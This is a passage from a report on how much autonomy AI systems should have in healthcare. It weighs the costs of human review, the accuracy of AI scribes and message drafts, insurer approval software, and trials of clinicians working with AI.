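| Harm remaining per case | $0.16 | $400 | $1,600 |

Reviewing every booking costs $2 per booking and saves an average of 64 cents, so it isn't worthwhile. It would become worthwhile if the AI got more than 6.25% of bookings wrong. The clinic can monitor the error rate by checking one booking in twenty, which costs an average of 10 cents across all bookings.

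For chemotherapy, careful review costs $30 per case and prevents $1,600 of harm. If the reviewers surrender and the catch rate falls to 0.2, the remaining harm rises from $400 to $1,600 per case, even though somebody still signs every order. Review would still prevent $400 of harm for $30, so the formula favors it over no review, but that doesn't make the arrangement acceptable.

Suppose the clinic's oncologists at present work without AI and get 1% of doses wrong, so that the expected harm is $1,000 per case. Having AI draft the doses would lower this to $400 with careful review but raise it to $1,600 with cognitive surrender, even under the same policy and with the same software. To improve on present care, reviewers would have to catch more than half of the AI's errors. If the clinic can't achieve that, it would do better to have the oncologist work out the dose first and use the AI as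 a second check.

Wrong overrides can make careless review do more harm than it prevents. Suppose reviewers change 1% of the correct doses, and each change does $100,000 of harm. This adds $980 per case, which brings the total cost of review to $1,010. Careful reviewers are still worth having, because they prevent $1,600 of harm per case. Reviewers who catch only a fifth of the errors prevent $400, so patients would be better off without their review.

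### Sending only some cases to a person

An average error rate can hide large differences between cases. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 bookings are routine and the AI gets 1% of them wrong, while 100 are unusual and it gets 11% wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. Reviewing all 1,000 bookings would cost $2,000 and prevent $640 of harm, while reviewing only the unusual ones would cost $200 and prevent $352 of harm.

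Chow (1957) studied a similar problem in machines that read printed characters and could reject an unclear character instead of guessing. He assigned a loss to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the policy that minimized the expected loss. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of Chow's rule, which rejects a case whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If the reviewer is imperfect but never makes a wrong override, a case should go to a person when its own chance of error exceeds *c*/(*d·h*). For the bookings, this threshold is again 6.25%.

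*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. This problem is a little less severe than it sounds, because the AI only has to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. But an overconfident AI will keep some cases that it should have handed over.

Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every rejection, whoever receives the case. A newer method, learning to defer, accounts for how well that person is likely to do. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces it to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, in which either the model or a human expert decides each case. Developers train a second program, the router, on records of how the AI and the experts performed. The router may leave a doubtful case with the AI if the expert would probably do worse.

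In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested a system that routes each case to an AI or a radiologist, using 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Routing cases between the AI and an unaided radiologist was no more accurate than using the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the system could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system sent 38% of cases to a radiologist.

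This is a large gain, and the router achieved it without using the images. A version given only the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, did as well as any other. That suggests a hospital could get much of the benefit from a written list of which findings go to whom. But Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' answers into one imaginary expert, so a real department with a particular radiologist on duty might do worse. Accuracy also counts a missed collapsed lung and a harmless false alarm as equal errors. The third option helped again on two larger sets of X-rays, but there the researchers had to simulate the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings.

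Handing a case from an AI to a clinician can affect how well the clinician does. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on AI confidence in medicine, cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments after learning that a model had abstained than when they had no model. A hospital should therefore measure how well its reviewers do on the cases the AI passes to them, rather than assume they do as well as usual.

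Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that who handles a case should depend on the patient's history, the importance of the decision, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians, as well as the AI's confidence. Their example is a tool that examines bowel biopsies, of which 30–40% are normal. Out-of-focus slides and samples of the wrong tissue would go to a pathologist alone. The AI could report some results by itself when it was confident they were normal, but a pathologist would check all abnormal results with the AI's help, however confident the AI was.

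Under this proposal, pathologists review the biopsies that the AI reports as cancer, so they have a chance to correct a false positive. Nobody rechecks the biopsies it reports as normal, so a patient whose cancer it misses may go untreated. Because each missed cancer is very harmful, the plan is safe only if such errors are extremely rare.

### What the formula misses

The formula treats errors as separate events, but software can repeat one fault many times. A 2% error rate might come from unrelated mistakes, or from one faulty rule that gives the wrong dose to every patient with a low body weight. As IMDRF noted in its 2014 framework, manufacturers can copy software widely and quickly send updates to every user. One bad update could affect thousands of patients before any of them shows signs of harm. A hospital can limit the damage by trying updates on one ward first and capping the number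 of actions the AI may take before someone reviews them.

Rare catastrophic errors are hard to include in an estimate of expected harm because tests usually miss them. An error that happens once in 100,000 cases and does $10 million of harm adds $100 to the expected harm of every case, more than three times the cost of reviewing a chemotherapy dose. A test of 1,000 cases has about a 99% chance of not containing this error. The clinic would then leave it out of the calculation and might wrongly conclude that review isn't worth the cost. This is a good reason to judge how severe an error could be before looking at the measured error rate.

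Averages can also conceal unequal harm. Suppose the 100 unusual bookings are for patients who need an interpreter. These patients are a tenth of the total but receive 11 of the 20 wrong bookings. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern, so Pan and colleagues make the institution responsible for finding it and for requiring closer review of the decisions it affects. The way a hospital estimates the cost of harm can also be unfair. If it values an injury by lost earnings, it will assign a low cost to an error that injures a retired patient.

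Some harms are hard to put a value on. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* grades AI systems partly by whether an error could distort a patient's understanding or leave out an important alternative. A patient who never heard about the alternative may recover well from the operation but still have lost a choice they had a right to make.

The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must themselves weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Because their argument is about responsibility, a lower error rate wouldn't refute it. It is persuasive for deciding whether to start chemotherapy, but much less so for booking the follow-up visit.

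### Published schemes for grading risk and autonomy

The best-known international scheme is IMDRF's 2014 framework, which grades the risk of medical software from category I (lowest) to category IV (highest). The category depends on how serious the patient's situation is and what people use the software's information for.

| Patient's situation | To treat or diagnose | To guide the next test or treatment | To inform, with no immediate action |
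|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that identifies the type of stroke a patient is having, so that doctors can choose the treatment, is in category IV. A calculator that helps people with diabetes work out an insulin dose is in category II. Software for the same disease can fall into different categories. Software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is cancerous is in category IV, but software that only supplies photographs and measurements to support a doctor's diagnosis is in category III. If a product has several uses, the riskiest one determines its category.

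The grid gives a useful first estimate of the stakes, but it can't determine the level of autonomy because it doesn't include the AI's error rate or the share of its errors that reviewers catch. Risk also doesn't always rise with autonomy. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that risk also depends on how invasive a procedure is and whether it is reversible, and that a higher level of autonomy isn't necessarily a better design.

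Other schemes grade autonomy directly. IMDRF's 2025 document describes four degrees, and Liu and Liu describe five, from A0 to A4. Liu and Liu emphasize the point where the AI begins to prepare actions that a person must approve and the point where it begins to act without approval for each case. Pan and colleagues use four tiers and reserve tier 0 for tasks that nobody may delegate. These schemes correspond only roughly to the four levels.

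| Level | IMDRF, 2025 | Liu and Liu | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: advises | Non-autonomous | A0, A1 | Tier 0, some of tiers 1 and 2 |
| 2: prepares an action for approval | Non-autonomous | A2 | Most of tiers 1 and 2 |
| 3: acts, with later review | Supervised | A3 | Tier 3 |
| 4: acts, and calls a person under set rules | Conditionally autonomous | A3, A4 | Tier 3 |

IMDRF's highest degree, independent operation, has no equivalent among the four levels because it never requires the software to call a person. IMDRF also groups levels 1 and 2 together, which hides an important difference. Surrender takes less effort at level 2, where a doctor can put the AI's answer into effect with a signature, than at level 1, where the doctor has to write the order.

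The newest proposal, in *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is an "AI Resident", named after doctors in training. The AI would prepare packages of low-risk work according to set protocols, with links to its sources, for a clinician to review. The design also deliberately slows people down before high-risk steps.

This is mostly level 2 for tasks with low stakes, where reviewing every case is least likely to be worth the cost. The idea could still work if one quick review covered a whole package. If checking a package took $2 of a clinician's time, the same as checking one booking, reviewing a package of four bookings would prevent $2.56 of harm and just cover its cost. This assumes the reviewer would still catch 80% of the errors when checking four bookings in the time usually spent on one.

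## Administrative tasks: notes, messages, scheduling and insurance approval

Some administrative errors only cost time or money, but others affect the patient's care. The next doctor learns what is wrong with the patient from the visit note, and an insurer's decision can settle whether the patient gets treatment at all. Hospitals that are new to AI often hear that they should automate paperwork first and leave clinical work for later, as Gupta recommended for India. This advice assumes that administrative errors don't affect care.

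### Visit notes

An AI scribe is software with level 2 autonomy that drafts the doctor's note from a recorded consultation. A microphone, often in a phone, records the conversation, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. A language model then rewrites the text as a structured note with the history, findings, diagnosis and plan. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it into the patient's record.

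*For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, whereas a note requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. A scribe that turns transcripts into notes therefore makes small clinical judgements at every visit, even if the hospital bought it to do a typist's job.

AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study at five US health systems comparing more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. Scribe users spent 13.4 minutes less a day in the electronic record and 16.0 minutes less on documentation, according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). These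 are reductions of 3% and 10%. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, but spent no less time on records outside working hours. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved more time, though only 32% used it that often.

Clinicians in that study weren't assigned to scribes at random, so those who used one may have differed from those who didn't in ways that affected the result. Two randomised trials avoid this problem. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 doctors either received one of two scribes or worked as usual for two months. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups used their scribe in only about three visits in ten, which probably reduced the measured effect.

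The second trial introduced an AI scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. However, a meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time savings as low-certainty. Its pooled estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase in time spent.

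Doctors tend to feel that they save much more time than software logs record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, yet most of the clinicians surveyed reported saving hours a week. The survey also included less frequent users, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the relief may come from not having to type while a patient is talking, which is a benefit in itself. But both offloading and surrender would reduce mental effort, so we can't tell which is happening from a doctor's report of feeling less burdened.

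The time saved also leaves little room for careful checking. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 16 minutes is 48 seconds per patient. That figure already accounts for whatever time doctors spent reading drafts during the study, but one more minute on each draft would cancel the gain.

### Errors in AI-written notes

Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, tested AI scribes by giving every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments on the 20 scribes the agency approved. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made up details, such as a blood test nobody had ordered or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen left out key details of a patient's mental health in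 at least one of the two notes.

These results had little influence on which vendors won approval. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the score, compared with 30% for a vendor's presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still qualify.

According to the medical publisher JMIR, doctors objected that the audit didn't account for their duty to review each note, and one pointed out that the tests dated from 2024. Newer versions may do better, and two recordings are too few to establish how often any one product makes mistakes. But vendors produced their notes offline and could have run each recording several times, so the results may overstate how well the products perform.

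The objection about review is weaker, because it assumes that review works. Ontario's doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended that vendors add this step. It would record who had accepted the note, but a hurried doctor could still confirm a note without reading it.

AI drafts of notes from real visits also contain serious errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis rated 356 drafts from their own clinics. They found omissions in 18.0% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another left out a discussion of weight loss and fatigue.

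The 31 doctors in this pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months. If the same rate applied to all the notes, about 400 contained a potentially serious error. Even if the doctors caught 90% of these errors, about 40 would have entered patients' records.

Nobody knows how many errors the doctors caught, because Taylor and colleagues rated the drafts but didn't check whether the errors remained in the signed notes. Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged, but this doesn't prove surrender, since they had found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. The difference between doctors is more revealing, as one changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this difference, but probably not all.

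AI scribes make more errors with some patients than with others. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 141 British general practitioners (GPs) who used scribes, and 32% said errors occurred often or always. The GPs reported the most problems when several people were speaking, when the patient had a complex history, or when the patient's first language wasn't English.

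When an AI scribe copies an interpreter's error into the note, the doctor can't easily catch it on review. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language heard the same wrong version, so the note would match the doctor's memory of the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreting errors, and they carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. In 10 of the errors, the interpreter had misreported the patient's words. One scribe repeated 8 of these and the other repeated all 10.

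### How a wrong note misleads the next clinician

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how, once a note is signed, other clinicians read it, copy it into later notes and summarise it in referrals, while billing staff and other AI tools also use it. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it.

One draft in the Davis pilot wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the doctor missed the error and signed the draft, a colleague might copy the diagnosis from the history into the list of current conditions, and a referral letter might repeat it. An AI summarizing the chart would then find diabetes in three places, all because of one mistake. A surgeon who read the summary would reasonably take the diagnosis as settled, and could reach the wrong plan despite reasoning carefully.

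AI summaries can introduce errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave mostly positive feedback on 147 summaries, but one summary described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as severe, which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Missing and confusing information was more common than invented information.

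Omissions are also the hardest errors to catch, as Sorin and Klang point out, because nothing in a note shows what is missing from it. The doctor has to compare the note with their memory of the conversation. AHRQ warns that this memory may be weaker when a scribe writes the note, since people retain information better when they have produced it themselves. Checking is therefore easiest straight after the visit, when the doctor still remembers it and nobody else has used the note. By the end of the week, correcting an error may mean finding every document that repeated it.

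### Replies to patients' messages

Many American health systems let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies. A clinician can edit the draft and send it, or ignore it and write a new one. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of the practice. In one simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if a clinician sent them as written.

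Clinicians used only 132 of the 1,570 AI drafts from Stanford's health system analysed in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). An AI checker found 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they discarded. The clinicians were evidently screening out bad drafts, especially ones that failed to answer the patient's question or included details from the wrong patient's chart.

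Subtler errors seemed to get past clinicians more easily. Failure to tell a patient to seek urgent care was slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used, and so was advice that conflicted with clinical guidelines. This is plausible, because a busy reader notices a wrong name at once but has to think about the case to notice missing advice. But the evidence is thin. The difference for missed urgent care was 1.1 percentage points, which could be one or two messages among 132 drafts. The checker also missed many of the errors a physician found. And clinicians may have corrected the drafts they used before sending them, so the study doesn't show what share of errors they caught.

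How clinicians edit AI drafts also matters. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced new errors. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice, which an AI can't do well without being told how the clinic works.

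AI drafts have not made replying much faster. One live study in Hu and colleagues' review found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or replying. In another, reading time went up, reply time stayed the same and the replies got longer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in AI drafts can give doctors more to edit.

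*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports the most favourable result, from a New York health system. The 75 professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts, and those who started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 seconds from scratch, according to NYU Stern. That saves 24 seconds on roughly one message in five, and the saving would disappear if clinicians spent more than about six seconds looking at each draft they rejected. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that got no response.

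Drafts may still be worth having. Clinicians in a study described by Hu and colleagues reported a lower workload and less exhaustion, even though their times didn't change. But a clinic that adopts drafts to save time has a reason to discourage the slow reading that a message about chest pain needs. It is safer to let AI answer questions about parking or opening hours by itself and to keep level 2 for any message that mentions a symptom, a drug or a test result.

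### Scheduling and reminders

Most scheduling errors, such as a double booking or a reminder with the wrong time, are cheap because somebody soon notices and rebooks. (A wrong reminder for a scan that requires fasting is more of a nuisance, but the hospital can usually repeat the preparation.)

Deciding who should be seen first is a different task, even when the same software does it. Suppose a family doctor refers a patient with rectal bleeding, and the AI files the referral as routine instead of urgent. The patient gets an appointment in four months and has no reason to suspect a mistake. If cancer is causing the bleeding, rebooking can't recover the lost months. A referral that never enters the queue is worse, because there is no appointment for anyone to question.

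A hospital can let software move a referral up the queue but require a clinician to approve any move down. This still carries risk because every patient who moves up makes others wait longer, and the urgent label becomes useless if the software applies it to too many cases. A daily list of referrals without an appointment would take little work and would catch the ones that go missing, even if no one doubted the AI.

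### Billing codes

After a visit, the clinic translates the note into codes for the diagnosis and services, and the insurer pays according to those codes. AI can suggest codes from the note it has written. Consultant360 reports that diagnostic codes became more accurate with AI-written notes in the UW Health trial. But Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that insurers and regulators worry that AI scribes may inflate bills by documenting more diagnoses and more complex care.

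A fuller note can both be more accurate and lead to a higher bill, because doctors who write notes in a hurry leave out conditions they dealt with. The higher bill becomes inflation when the note goes beyond the evidence. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* calls this unsupported addition, and warns that it can be plausible and sit in otherwise acceptable text. The paper also describes the loss of qualifiers. If "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia", the hospital may bill for a disease the patient never had.

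A clinic can easily correct a billing code before it sends the bill. Afterwards, it may have to repay the insurer, and a false diagnosis may remain in the patient's record. The clinic is also less likely to notice errors that raise the bill than errors that lower it, because only underpayments lose it money. A useful audit therefore compares a random sample of codes with what happened in the visit and counts errors in each direction. If the AI wrote both the note and the codes, checking one against the other would miss errors that appear in both.

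### Insurance approval

Many US insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Reviewers compare the request with the insurer's coverage rules. Few patients can pay for an operation or a month in a nursing home themselves, so this administrative decision often determines whether they get treatment. Mistakes in notes can give the insurer grounds to refuse, for example if the rules cover a knee operation only after physiotherapy has failed and the scribe left out the physiotherapy.

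In March 2023, ProPublica reported the best-known case of careless review, which didn't depend on sophisticated AI. Cigna's PXDX system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim matched the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for. It flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that PXDX was simple sorting software that sped up payment, and that it didn't block care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still have to pay the bill. Formally, this was level 2, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' catch rate can't have been much above zero. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed.

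The lawsuits over nH Predict concern patients who were still receiving care. The program estimates how long someone will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth ran the program. They alleged that the company used the estimates to stop payment against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the program helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. A similar suit against Humana began in December 2023. The 2025 rulings against Cigna and UnitedHealth didn't decide whether either company had wrongly denied care.

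The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denials across all Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, in 2023. 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals changed just under a tenth of all denials. It is unknown how many of the other denials were wrong, but an insurer could find out by having independent clinicians review a random sample.

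Traditional Medicare has used little prior authorization, but in January 2026 it began a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which is due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, and a licensed clinician must make any denial. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare adjusts that share for the quality of their work, but the clinicians who are supposed to catch wrongful denials still work for companies that profit from denying requests.

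Several states have passed laws on who may deny requests for insurance approval. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials. An Arizona law effective from July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement. But states generally can't regulate health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills directly, and most Americans with insurance through work are in such plans.

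### Automating approvals but not denials

The state laws allow software to approve a request while a clinician decides any refusal. A wrong approval usually wastes money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, so under the earlier review formula, checking denials is worthwhile even when checking approvals isn't. Approvals are also far more common, with Medicare Advantage plans denying only 6.4% of requests in 2023, according to KFF. If software approved 90 of every 100 requests, the same number of reviewers would have ten times as long for each of the remaining ten. In June 2025, the main US health insurers pledged to move toward this arrangement by issuing most electronic approvals immediately from 2027 and keeping clinicians in charge of medical denials.

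Automatic approval can lead to unnecessary operations, which waste money and can injure patients. Clinics that learn which phrases trigger an approval may also start to include them in every request. Software should therefore approve only treatments with low risk and moderate cost, and the insurer should check a sample of its approvals.

More seriously, a reviewer may treat the software's failure to approve a request as a recommendation to deny it. The reviewer knows that the AI has cleared the easy cases and may assume that something is wrong with the rest. A law that requires a clinician to decide can't ensure that the clinician thinks about the request, as the batches at Cigna showed. An insurer that wanted real review would have clinicians read each request before seeing the AI's assessment and write a reason specific to the patient, and it wouldn't reward them for denials.

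A delay can also have the same effect as a denial. If software approves simple requests in seconds while the others wait for weeks, patients with unusual diseases will go without treatment even though nobody has refused them. Federal rules that took effect in 2026 require many plans, including Medicare Advantage, to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. These deadlines help only if the insurer employs enough clinicians to meet them without rushing.

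The levels in this table are starting points for an organisation that has not yet measured its own error and catch rates.

| Task | Worst plausible error | Can anyone reverse it? | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | Patient misses a visit | Usually, by rebooking | 4 |
| Routine booking | Visit in the wrong week | Usually, by rebooking | 4, with sample checks |
| Ranking referrals by urgency | A patient with cancer waits as a routine case | No, the lost time is gone | 3 to move a patient up, 2 to move one down |
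| Visit notes | A wrong drug or missing symptom misleads later clinicians | Easily before signing, with difficulty once others have copied it | 2 |
| Replies about practical matters | Patient goes to the wrong place | Usually | 4 |
| Replies about symptoms, drugs or results | Patient with an emergency stays at home | Often not | 2 |
| Billing codes | A false diagnosis inflates the bill and stays in the record | Easily before billing, with difficulty afterwards | 2, or 3 for simple visits if the review comes before billing |
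| Insurance approvals | Insurer pays for a needless and harmful treatment | The money sometimes, the treatment often not | 4 for low-risk treatments, otherwise 2 |
| Insurance denials | Patient goes without necessary treatment | Often not, even after a successful appeal | 1, with the clinician judging the request first |

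## Diagnosis and treatment: AI advising a clinician compared with AI alone

When AI advises on diagnosis or treatment, a clinician usually makes the final decision and can ignore the advice. The American Medical Association wants to keep it that way, and in August 2026 it published a framework insisting that doctors remain central to patient care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). But a clinician with AI often does worse than the AI would do alone, and the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argues that AI should handle some medical tasks by itself.

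### How much AI helps clinicians

Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians performed seven percentage points better with AI than without it, as Gupta reported in the Hindustan Times. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes as less often than expected. Although AI tends to improve a clinician's work, adding a clinician therefore doesn't reliably improve on AI alone.

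Some of the best results for clinicians working with AI come from tools that help them find abnormalities in images. In MASAI, a Swedish trial described by Sánchez, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by standard double reading. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so the extra detections weren't accompanied by more missed cancers. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer or tested AI alone.

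Open-ended diagnosis is harder to improve. Goh and colleagues gave 50 general physicians six written cases in a 2024 trial. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% scored by those who couldn't, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Tool design may be part of the problem. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a customised GPT that combined its own assessment with theirs and criticised both. These clinicians scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources.

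### How a team can do worse than its better member

Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor working alone gets 800 right, including 60 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. If the doctor could always pick the right answer when either of them had it, they would get 960 right together. In practice, the doctor sees the AI's answer and has to decide whether to believe it. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen.

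| | Right answers in the AI's 900 correct cases | Right answers in the AI's 100 wrong cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Doctor who overrides one answer in ten at random | 810 | 10 at most | 820 at most |
| Doctor who spoils 72 right answers and corrects 30 wrong ones | 828 | 30 | 858 |
| Doctor who spoils 18 right answers and corrects 40 wrong ones | 882 | 40 | 922 |

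The doctor who scored 858 with the AI's help did better than she would have alone, but worse than the AI alone. She overrode correct advice 72 times. She also followed some wrong advice. Of the 100 cases the AI got wrong, she would have got 60 right on her own, but she got only 30 right with its help.

Both mistakes come from not knowing which answers to trust. A doctor who overrides the AI at random rejects nine right answers for every wrong one, because the AI gives nine times as many right answers. To beat the AI, she has to correct more errors than she introduces, which gets harder as the AI improves.

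In the experiments with planted errors, doctors followed wrong advice. Radiologists in another study made the opposite mistake and gave the AI's output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports the study from a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, but access to it did not improve their performance on average.

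A similar pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and compared each human-AI team with its better member working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone when the human was the better member, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting wrong answers.

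Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers. Human-AI teams again beat humans alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Results varied a great deal between experiments, so these averages predict little about any particular hospital. Matching the better of the two is also a demanding standard, because a hospital has to test both to know which is better.

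Teams in the newer analysis did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, although the researchers caution that this comparison can't establish cause. Another way to avoid bad overrides is to collect the opinions separately and combine them. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 cases. Combinations of physicians and language models were more accurate than either group alone, because their errors differed. This suggests that doctors know things the AI doesn't, and that much of this knowledge is lost when one doctor must accept or reject one answer.

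### The Kenyan trial

Most of these studies scored diagnoses, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) also reports what happened to the patients. It analyses 9,347 visits to 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The patients were treated by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an assistant based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The assistant read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern. Officers could ignore the signal.

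Kenyan family physicians then graded the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. (Failure included unresolved symptoms and death.)

Those raw percentages are slightly misleading, because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with either a small benefit or none. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair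 of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

Some of the measured improvement in diagnosis may also reflect more complete notes rather than better diagnosis, because the physicians graded written notes and the assistant prompted officers to fill gaps in them. The trial found no significant difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly for fever or prescribed malaria drugs unnecessarily.

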